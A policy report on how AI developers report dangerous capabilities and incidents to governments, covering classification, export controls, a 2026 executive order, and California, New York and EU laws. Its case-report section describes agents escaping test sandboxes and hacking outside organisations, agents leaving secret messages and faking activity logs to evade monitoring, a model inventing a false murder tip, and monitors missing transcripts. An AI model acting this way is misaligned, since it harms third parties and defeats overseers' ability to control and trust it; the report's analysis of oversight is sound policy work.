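Nuclear weapons need a separate arrangement because so much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Since 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons. The agency supplied warning signs that help distinguish a worrying conversation from one about, say, reactors or medicine, because it couldn't give Anthropic a list of weapons secrets to block. Anthropic used these signs to build a filter, which sorted 96% of conversations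 correctly in early tests. That is promising, but it doesn't show how the filter would perform on real traffic, where dangerous conversations are extremely rare.

### The 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 added a review for models with advanced hacking capabilities. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), agencies must develop a classified set of tests, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence.

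The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come earlier than the public release that people often cite. Just Security notes that the order never states what the access is for, although press reports suggest that officials would use it to find and fix weaknesses. If so, the partners are important because the NSA can find a flaw in a water company's software, but the software's maker has to repair it.

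The order's tests cover only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens wouldn't be a covered model. CAISI might still detect that ability under its own agreements.

The voluntary system had an eventful first summer.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs the order |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
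| June 26 | The department eases the restriction on Mythos 5 for named partners. OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request |
| July 8 | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| August 3 | An official confirms that the voluntary framework is complete |
| August 4 | Leading developers meet officials at the White House and agree to the framework |

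Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The organisation is a liberal think tank that often criticises this president, but its argument is hard to dismiss. A company that sees a rival lose its main product for 19 days will probably agree to the next request, and may become more careful about what it volunteers. As far as the public record shows, the June order didn't follow from anything Anthropic had reported, so silence wouldn't have protected it. Even so, lawyers at another developer could easily conclude that it is safer not to disclose a worrying test result.

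### What developers promise to tell governments

Many developers have published safety frameworks that explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria, including whether the company had made firm promises to share information with governments and other developers.

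Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90%. Amazon scored 75%, Google DeepMind 50% and OpenAI 10%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less.

Developers' commitments on informing governments differ mostly in their wording. In a policy it has since revised, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. Google DeepMind said it aimed to tell "appropriate government authorities" if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed a material risk to public safety. An official couldn't tell from that sentence whether to expect notice or which agency would receive it. OpenAI mentioned working with government but didn't specify what it would share.

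These scores are a poor guide to what companies do. OpenAI scored 10% but showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and the model's capabilities before the launch. A written promise is still valuable because it remains in place when management changes and gives employees something to cite when a colleague would rather wait. It also lets an agency prepare for the call.

Stelling and colleagues also checked whether companies promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, and all 12 scored zero. If an outside evaluator found the water company problem, the developer could ask for a softer report without violating its own framework.

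### How classification works

A developer that reports a finding may soon have to deal with classification rules. A 2009 executive order sets the general rules in the United States. The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they have formally authorized can classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its release could do. Other officials can't classify new information, but they must carry over the existing markings when they use classified material in a new document.

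The information must also belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control. So a developer can't classify its own discovery, and an official normally can't either if the developer made it alone. In the example, the 11 successes out of 20 would remain the developer's information. If CAISI repeated the test using a secret list of weaknesses in real water systems, the government could classify that result. The developer could still discuss its own test freely, but its staff would need permission to see CAISI's better version.

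To read classified information, a person must have a security clearance, sign a secrecy agreement, and need the information for a particular task. A clearance requires a background investigation, can take months to get, and normally goes only to American citizens. A company that wants to store classified information on its premises needs its own clearance, and the government checks whether foreigners own or control the company.

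People usually have to read the most sensitive intelligence in a secure room, with their phones and laptops left outside. An engineer therefore can't read a report alongside the safeguard's code and has to work from memory. The engineer also can't discuss the secret parts with uncleared colleagues.

Agencies can share part of a classified report with developers by writing an unclassified extract. Intelligence officers sometimes put a "tear line" in a report. The text below the line omits sources and methods, so the recipient can pass it on. For example, the text above the line might explain how a spy learned that a foreign group wanted to use a certain jailbreak, while the text below it would describe only the jailbreak.

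Nuclear information has stricter rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons unless the government has declassified it. People often call this information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. The government maintains that the restriction applies even to ideas that private citizens work out from public sources.

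In 1979 the government used this law to get a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after other people published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional. The question matters again because an AI model might combine harmless public facts into a correct piece of weapon design. The 2024 proposal warned that a tester who received nuclear secrets this way might face criminal penalties. A developer should therefore consult the Energy Department before testing a model's knowledge of bombs, and run the tests with experts who hold security clearances.

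### When the government can't explain itself

Suppose CAISI's secret test shows that the model can break into almost any water system that uses one make of pump controller. If the name of the controller is classified, an official may be able to tell the developer only that the model is too dangerous to release. The developer's engineers then have to guess what to block. They could make the model refuse all questions about pumps, but that would deny plumbers legitimate help and might still not prevent the attack.

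In GAO's 2023 review, agencies and industry bodies both named limited sharing of classified or sensitive information as a difficulty. The dispute over Fable shows how this problem could arise with AI. Anthropic says the letter it received on June 12 gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the government had given it only spoken evidence of a possible jailbreak. However, the government was using export controls in this case, and its reasons for not giving details aren't public.

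Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, relays a Reuters report that the government's letter cited the danger of Chinese and Russian military intelligence exploiting the models. This general reason might justify the order, but it wouldn't help an engineer repair a safeguard. The engineer needs the prompts, the model's answers and an explanation of why an expert found them alarming.

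Testers have good reason to keep their exact questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to refuse those questions but still answer similar ones. An attacker who saw them might also learn what to ask. But a tester could still describe the type of request that needs blocking and offer to check the fix with questions the developer hadn't seen.

### When a finding can't travel

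Restrictions can also keep a developer's knowledge inside the company, or even inside part of it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos or Fable. Anthropic turned both models off for all customers to make sure it complied.

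Two weeks later, the department allowed Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Until then, a foreign engineer who knew the model's safeguards well couldn't legally use it to investigate the reported weakness. The order's wording would also have barred staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, who had helped test Fable before its release.

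Classification can have the same effect. Suppose the developer gives the water company finding to the government, which adds secret evidence and classifies the combined report. A cleared manager knows what is wrong but can't tell the uncleared team that trains the model. The coordinator can't warn the other developers, though their next models may well have the same skill. The developer can still share its original result, but its lawyers may be nervous about sending rivals something that closely resembles classified material.

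Telling rivals also has risks. Security companies would pay for a model that is very good at finding flaws, so the news might encourage another developer to train for the same skill. A short warning could include a request that rivals test their models against industrial control software before release, but leave out the tools that raised the score from 3 to 11. It would be less useful than the full report but could go out the same day.

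### Remedies and their costs

Agencies could give security clearances to a few people at each developer before an incident occurs. These should include someone who works on safeguards, since a cleared lawyer can understand that there is a problem but probably can't fix it. This is fairly easy with five large companies but much harder with a small developer or a university team, and it leaves out foreign staff. Cleared employees may also have to ask colleagues to make changes without being able to tell them why.

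Unclassified extracts can reach more people. For example, the nuclear warning signs allowed Anthropic's engineers to build a filter without learning how to make a nuclear weapon. Agencies should prepare such extracts for the most worrying capabilities in advance, when they have weeks to remove the secrets. However, an extract may omit the detail that matters, and a hostile government that obtains it can guess what American officials know.

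The 2009 order also lets an agency head disclose classified information to an uncleared person in an emergency, if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. A channel should have the phone numbers needed to request such a disclosure, but it shouldn't depend on this provision, because a capability that nobody has yet misused will rarely look like an imminent threat.

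A written agreement may be more useful than a security clearance when the findings are the developer's own. The government could promise that receiving a report won't restrict the developer's original results. It could also promise that the developer may send a short warning to named contacts at other companies within two days unless a senior official objects in writing. The official would have to say which law applied and when the restriction would end. The government would give up some control, and a harmful detail might get out if an official was slow to read a report. The Energy Department would need a separate rule for nuclear findings.

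De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests publishing the threshold for review while keeping the testing methods secret. Export controls on encryption worked this way for years. Companies could look up the permitted key length without knowing how the government broke codes. Hacking skill is harder to measure than key length. Computing power is easy to measure, but a developer can improve a model after training with little extra computing power and stay under a threshold based on it. With a public list of skills, such as breaking into industrial systems without human help, developers would at least know what to test for.

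The public can currently see very little of the system. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework it completed in August, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller AI labs are unhappy about this. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments, a question that presumably matters to Britain's testers.

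De Mooy adds that about 100 organisations have early access to models, that there are no published rules for choosing these organisations, and that the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The Center for American Progress points out that a president could secretly give early access to one political party and refuse it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out because the rules and the list of organisations are both secret.

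Keeping a test question secret may stop someone from learning how to attack a water company. The benefit of hiding how many models the government has reviewed, or how long the reviews took, is much less clear. De Mooy recommends publishing those figures every year and letting a developer release its model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power. The deadline would discourage officials from delaying a company they disliked. But an understaffed agency might run out of time to review a dangerous model, so it would need a quick way to ask a court or another independent body for an extension.

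Congress can also check information that is kept from the public. Its intelligence committees already read classified reports, and the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill De Mooy describes, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when a serious incident is reported. To cover the water company finding, Congress would need to make sure that this duty also applied before an attack.

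## Case reports from 2026: AI agents that acted outside their instructions

When an AI agent enters somebody else's system, it does so at a definite time and there is somebody to notify, whereas it can be hard to say when testers discovered a dangerous capability. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Developers had to report these control incidents before the White House had asked anyone to design a process for receiving them.

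### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI disclosed this by publishing a technical report and allowed an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It also reported the incident to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises the most powerful general-purpose models.

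OpenAI may not have had to tell any government about the break-in. No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report an escaped agent, and California's law probably didn't apply because it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Even in Europe, it is unclear whether the break-in was serious enough to require a report.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and opened an investigation. Other developers could respond by sending fuller reports. They could also conclude that a report can start an investigation even when the law may not have required the report, and ask their lawyers whether they can avoid sending one. The AI Office was probably right to reject a report it thought inadequate, since accepting it would have invited more like it. But regulators can make developers less likely to avoid reporting by publishing an example of a report they would accept.

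Critics have also objected to the use of METR to investigate. According to CyberScoop, they say that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known non-profits and research organisations to test their models and respond to incidents, and ask why the companies don't hire established security firms. A serious case probably needs both METR, which knows how AI agents behave, and an incident response firm, which knows how to reconstruct a break-in. A standing channel could include a list of investigators that developers and the government have both approved in advance, so that nobody has to choose one while under suspicion.

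After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, without waiting to complete its own investigation. A standing channel would have given OpenAI a named contact to use instead of the public inbox, and a rule in that channel allowing short, provisional reports would have given it less reason to wait.

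In another case, Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. Google and the lab could each easily have assumed that the other would report the incident. An agreement for a channel should make one of them responsible for reporting, presumably the developer, because it is the one the government already knows.

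### A visa form and a police tip

In one test that Anthropic disclosed in October, a model had to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that. Hoefer puts the total at 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, and an official there said that nobody had hacked or compromised its systems.

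In the other test, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for sending the Philadelphia police tips about an unsolved killing. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the start of the model's message: "I may have information regarding this case." The model added that it recalled seeing someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

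Three news reports supply most of the dates. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) covers the visa applications. *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (Novaknown, 2026) reports when the model sent the tip and when Anthropic found it, and *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News) reports when the police heard.

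| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic told the affected body | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visa application | May 2026 | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |
| Nineteen more applications | August 2026 | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |
| False police tip | July 18, 2026 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

Anthropic gave its own account on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company said it had briefed the White House and notified every federal, state and local agency involved. It didn't name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Officials at the State Department and the Philadelphia police made their organisations' involvement public.

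### Slow detection

The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip in its logs and another nine to tell the police. Under a rule requiring notice within three days of discovery, the police would have heard only six days sooner. If Anthropic had checked the logs every week, the police would have heard by early August, even if Anthropic had still taken nine days to tell them.

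A deadline that runs from discovery also favours careless developers, because a developer that never reads its logs won't discover incidents and so can't miss the deadline. An agreement for an AI channel should set how often developers must review their agents' logs and how soon they must report what they find.

METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. Anthropic found the first three break-ins by its models, which it announced on July 30, by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. SecurityWeek reports that this scan missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR. The batch contained a fourth break-in, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus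 4.6 got into another organisation's system.

That incident came to light because outsiders had asked to look at other incidents. An audit can therefore be useful even if the auditor finds nothing, because the developer has to review its own files to prepare.

### The federal response

On September 29, ten days before Anthropic's disclosures, President Trump released an accord with leading AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia all signed this White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Federal documents now apply the administration's term for AI to CAISI too, calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

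Fischer and Presta describe the accord as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump has called it "morally binding", which suggests that a court would not enforce it. Its value for incident reporting is uncertain. The White House task force on AI later mentioned a memorandum of understanding with developers, evidently the accord, and told companies to honour their obligations, but quoted no clause about notification.

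The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, issued that statement on October 9, the day Anthropic contacted it. It said companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm, and that this process "is not optional". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

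The demand applies to every AI company, whether or not it signed the accord, but the statement left out most of what a developer would need to know to comply:

- It didn't define an incident, so a developer can't tell whether a blocked login attempt counts.
- It gave no deadline except "immediately", and didn't say whether Anthropic's nine or so days had been too long.
- It named no office or phone number.
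- It set no penalty for staying silent.

In the economic models, a duty to report works only if a firm risks a penalty for hiding something. The government can still act against a company that disobeys, as it did in June when export controls forced Anthropic to turn off two models. But a threat that depends on officials' discretion is a poor substitute for a known penalty, because a developer may fear it as much after reporting an incident as after hiding one.

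The task force also expects companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. This is reasonable after a crime, but making it a condition of every incident report mixes incident response with law enforcement, roles that advisers on CERTs have long wanted to separate. Engineers may be slower to report an incident if the police could follow up.

The task force's wording won't have encouraged other developers to report incidents either. Anthropic wrote of "unintended model actions", while the task force called the same events "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, and nobody at Anthropic appears to have had one. A lawyer deciding whether another developer should voluntarily report a similar incident would notice that officials had used this language about a company that reported itself.

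At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted its charter and put Emil Michael, a Department of War official and one of its vice chairs, in charge of building a reporting system. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. According to Stan, adopting the charter began a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. If Michael's system takes that long, developers will have spent four months under an order to report immediately, with no finished process for doing so.

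Attendees at the meeting discussed no new laws or rules, but the task force agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability". Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, and the National Cyber Director will run a separate working group on the accord.

Most of the delay in the Philadelphia case came before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. If the audits that companies accepted in the accord cover their agents' logs, those audits may therefore help more in similar cases than a faster reporting system would.

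### The October practices

On October 16, the day after the task force's meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. The practices cover incident handling from preparation to reporting, and several are directly relevant to an incident channel.

| Subject | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Affected parties | Coordinate with them after an incident, and give outsiders a way to report one to the developer |
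| Government | Notify it, with channels for sharing information with NIST, the NSA and CISA |
| Public | Share information about what happened |
| Near-misses | Decide in advance how to recognise them and how to score their severity |
| Evidence | Keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, reconstruct what the agent did and find the root cause |

The agencies also recommend after-action reports and drills that include reporting. Both would have helped in the autumn. A developer that had rehearsed telling a foreign government about a breach would presumably have discovered in advance that it had only a public inbox to write to.

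Near-misses are the most useful addition, since no law clearly covers them. If a firewall stops an agent ten times in a month, the developer learns which password agents tend to look for, and other developers could use this information before one of their own agents gets through. Hoefer argues that a collection of such reports could show which controls fail repeatedly and which alarming events rarely lead to harm. This depends on developers classifying events in the same way. The agencies tell each organisation to set its own severity scores, and list a common scoring approach as an area for future work. Until there is one, developers may rate the same near-miss differently, for example as "serious" or "moderate".

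The practices and the NSA's press release of October 20 define control incidents differently. The practices count an incident whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer, while the press release describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. If an agent escaped its test environment and moved around the developer's own network, that would be an incident under the practices but possibly not under the press release. A busy security team could easily read only the press release and miss the broader definition.

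The Philadelphia tip is a hard case even under the full definition, which requires the agent's action to be "uninstructed". According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy things, open accounts, log in, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms. It had also told the model to perform tasks on whatever page it reached. The tip is better read as a control incident, because the definition includes implicit limits and anybody designing the test would have objected to inventing a witness in a murder case. But a developer that wanted to keep quiet could argue that the model was doing as it was told. Michael's process should therefore ask for reports of doubtful cases and let officials classify them.

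### What affected organisations get

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism has force because the agencies' advice is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and much of it concerns what happens inside a developer. The practices are also voluntary, so a company whose server an agent has entered can't insist on any of them.

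Victims of these incidents depend on the developer more than victims of ordinary hacking do. The Philadelphia police had the tip in their records for 81 days without knowing that an AI model had written it. A company would have as little reason to suspect an agent, and after 81 days it may have deleted the logs needed to find out what the agent did. If the agent left a stolen password in a shared file, somebody else could have used it in the meantime.

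A first message to an affected organisation could be short, with only the time of the incident, the internet address or account the agent used, what the agent did, whether the weakness it used can still be exploited, and the name of someone to call. The State Department would have needed only a list of the 20 applications to remove them. Anthropic could have sent such a message on the day it found each incident and investigated the cause afterwards, which is the lesson OpenAI drew from Australia.

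Fischer and Presta explain that criminal law offers victims little help because intent is hard to prove when an AI system acted by itself. On October 9, the task force went further than the law and demanded that Anthropic immediately provide "remediation services" to affected bodies and any Americans harmed. It is unclear what those services would be for a police department that received one false tip in its spam folder, but they could be valuable to a small company that has to rebuild a server.

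Victims may also disagree with the government about publicity. The task force told Anthropic that it expected full transparency towards the public, while organisations in the same cases had asked Anthropic not to name them. A hospital with an unrepaired security hole has good reason to keep its name out of the news. Under a standing channel, the victim and the coordinator could be told everything immediately, and the method and the developer's name could be published first. The victim's name could follow once the hole was closed, if there was any public interest in knowing it.

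### Building a channel during a crisis

From October 7 to October 9, Anthropic contacted the Philadelphia police, the State Department and the task force on successive days, and it also notified the other agencies involved. A week later, the next developer with an incident had even more to consider, because the task force wanted immediate disclosure, Michael was going to build a system for it, and three other agencies had offered to receive information voluntarily. If the incident touched a government website, the developer would also need to call the agency that ran it. Each step made sense separately, but nobody had yet told developers whom to call first.

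A developer that writes to the Department of War before writing to CISA can lose the 2015 Act's protection against lawsuits. Officials would probably have noticed this if they had had a few quiet months to plan.

Crises also draw attention to whatever has just embarrassed the government. Anthropic considers the October cases significantly less severe than the break-ins it disclosed in July and September, in which its models hacked outside systems. Yet the forms sent to government offices were what led to the White House's demand. The White House may have been running out of patience by October, and a federal visa system is a legitimate concern. But a channel designed around those cases might work well for embarrassing forms and poorly for a theft of model weights, where the government has to act within hours and has its own information to share.

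Building in a hurry has some merit, though. Researchers proposed a federal coordinator for dangerous AI capabilities in June 2024, and more than two years later no federal office was doing the whole job. After the visa disclosures, an official had the task of building a reporting system within a week. The first CERT also grew out of an emergency, the Morris worm, and its model has lasted for decades. Officials should probably use the attention while they have it to name a receiving office and a phone number, and leave harder questions, such as penalties and safe harbours, for Congress later.

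### Incidents that nobody disclosed

The public knows about a handful of control incidents in detail. Many of the developers' researchers told CyberScoop or others that hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. These are guesses, but if they are roughly right, the published cases are a tiny sample, and developers chose most of them. Like the published misuse cases, they can't show how common the problem is or which developer has it worst.

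Developers also supplied most of the facts. Anthropic itself judged that the October cases had "minimal real-world impact", and outsiders can't easily check this because most of the affected organisations remain unnamed. The two cases that became known support that judgement, since the police never acted on the tip and the State Department never processed the applications, but they may also be the two that were easiest to talk about.

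The October cases were over by the time Anthropic reported them, so nobody had to stop a running agent while officials warned its next target. They therefore provide little evidence of how either side would perform in an emergency. There is also no comparable developer that already had a standing channel. OpenAI took a month to write to Australia, which is good evidence that a missing contact and a habit of finishing the investigation first can delay a warning. Estimating how much of that delay a channel would remove would require more cases, with the dates of discovery and notice recorded in each.

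Future counts will also be hard to interpret. Anthropic said in its October 9 report that it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. An agent without internet access can't send a tip to the police, so Anthropic may well report fewer incidents of this kind in early 2027 even if its models behave no better.

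## Reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union

AI developers published most of what the public knows about the control incidents of 2026, usually by choice. No US federal law generally requires them to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm, according to Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that partly fill this gap. Illinois has too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

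The table compares the text of California's *SB 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* with the EU's AI Act. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, fills in the details of the EU's rules.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that use, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model | The same | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
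| What counts | Four narrow kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
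| Who receives it | The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and sometimes national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law, but officials may pass it to other agencies | The same | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
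| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duty in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

Both state laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. In the EU, developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the law.

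New York's deadline is shorter than California's and also better designed. A developer in California could argue that it hasn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until it finishes investigating. In New York, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia about a breach while it investigated, a delay that would have been harder to justify under New York's wording. But neither law specifies how often a developer must read its agents' logs.

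New York also comes closer to creating a standing channel. Large developers must give the state three named contacts and pay a share of the new office's costs, which should protect it from the staff shortages CISA has had. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation. However, both laws still mostly require developers to inform the state. Neither state has to warn other developers about what it learns, and neither law requires a developer whose agent breaks into an organisation to tell that organisation. Other developers are guaranteed only an annual summary with the names removed, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

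The state fines are small for large AI developers. Suppose admitting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers. By Laube and Böhme's rule, a fine of $1 million would make reporting worthwhile only if the chance of an audit exposing the incident were at least 95%. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, and a chance of about 3% would be enough. A developer may report for other reasons, such as to avoid a scandal if someone else reveals the incident. The state fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a start-up with a very powerful model and few customers must report incidents but wouldn't be fined for failing to.

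### What counts as an incident

The two states' four kinds of critical safety incident are:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

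A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.

Most of the events that an AI channel needs to carry fall outside this list.

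| Event | California and New York | EU | 
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within five days under the code |
| A gang directs a model to attack hospitals with ransomware | Probably no report, because people are supervising the attack | Report if it causes serious harm |
| An agent breaks into another company, and nobody is hurt | Report only if the deception clause applies | Unclear |
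| Testers find that a model can design pathogens | No incident report, though a summary of the developer's internal risk assessments might mention it | No incident report, though the developer's safety report on the model should cover it |
| A firewall stops an agent from escaping | No report unless the deception clause applies | Probably no report |

As the first row shows, a developer that lost the complete weights of its best model to a foreign intelligence service would have no duty to report the loss to California unless someone died or was injured as a result. By then it would be too late for the government to recover the files.

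SB 53's whistleblower provisions cover theft of model weights that causes "damage to, or loss of, property", but its reporting provisions don't. The property wording seems to remain from an earlier, broader definition. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

### Why California didn't require a report on Hugging Face

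At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES official, said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The agency later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Its view fits most of the law's definition of a reportable incident, because the break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

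The deception clause makes it less clear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The clause doesn't require any injury, but it excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion looks narrower than that, because it covers tests meant to find out whether a model will deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. METR later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds very much like deception to defeat monitoring.

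California would still have had to show that this behaviour demonstrated a materially increased risk of a catastrophe, and reasonable officials could disagree about that. But Snow gave his answer before METR published its findings in late August, so Cal OES should probably have reconsidered the question, and the public record doesn't show whether it did.

EU authorities learned of the break-in from OpenAI. The EU's code lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, as a separate category with a five-day deadline, so a signatory has more reason to report a break-in that injures nobody. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident still requires one of the listed harms, so it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report. OpenAI may also have chosen to send a report that might not have been required rather than risk a fine based on its worldwide turnover.

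### The first year of SB 53

California has not published a count of the reports it has received. The first annual summary isn't due until 2027, and if it covers only one or two reports, officials may struggle to describe them without revealing who sent them. Developers and members of the public can file through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but the portal's existence doesn't show that anyone has used it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

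Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describe the law as a way out of a dilemma. If lawmakers regulate AI too early, they may lock in bad rules, and if they wait, society is exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices, makes them disclose evidence about those practices, and gives officials a way to check it. The report says that early choices, including how California sorts information about incidents, will shape its approach for years, and that the state will need to ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents. (One of the report's writers has since joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic, so its authors know the subject well but aren't all outsiders to it.)

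If the purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence, its incident reporting did poorly in 2026. The state government counts dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and it learned about the best-known one from a public announcement. The summaries of internal risk that large developers must send, normally every three months, may have been more useful, but outsiders can't tell because the summaries are confidential.

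The politics have shifted as a result. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now wants a stronger version of a law it had opposed. OpenAI may be sincere, but it also has a commercial reason, since it has already suffered the embarrassment of disclosure and a broader duty would expose its rivals to the same embarrassment. On November 18 the state government proposed expanding incident reporting and giving itself the power to order a dangerous model shut down (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would have to act on these recommendations.

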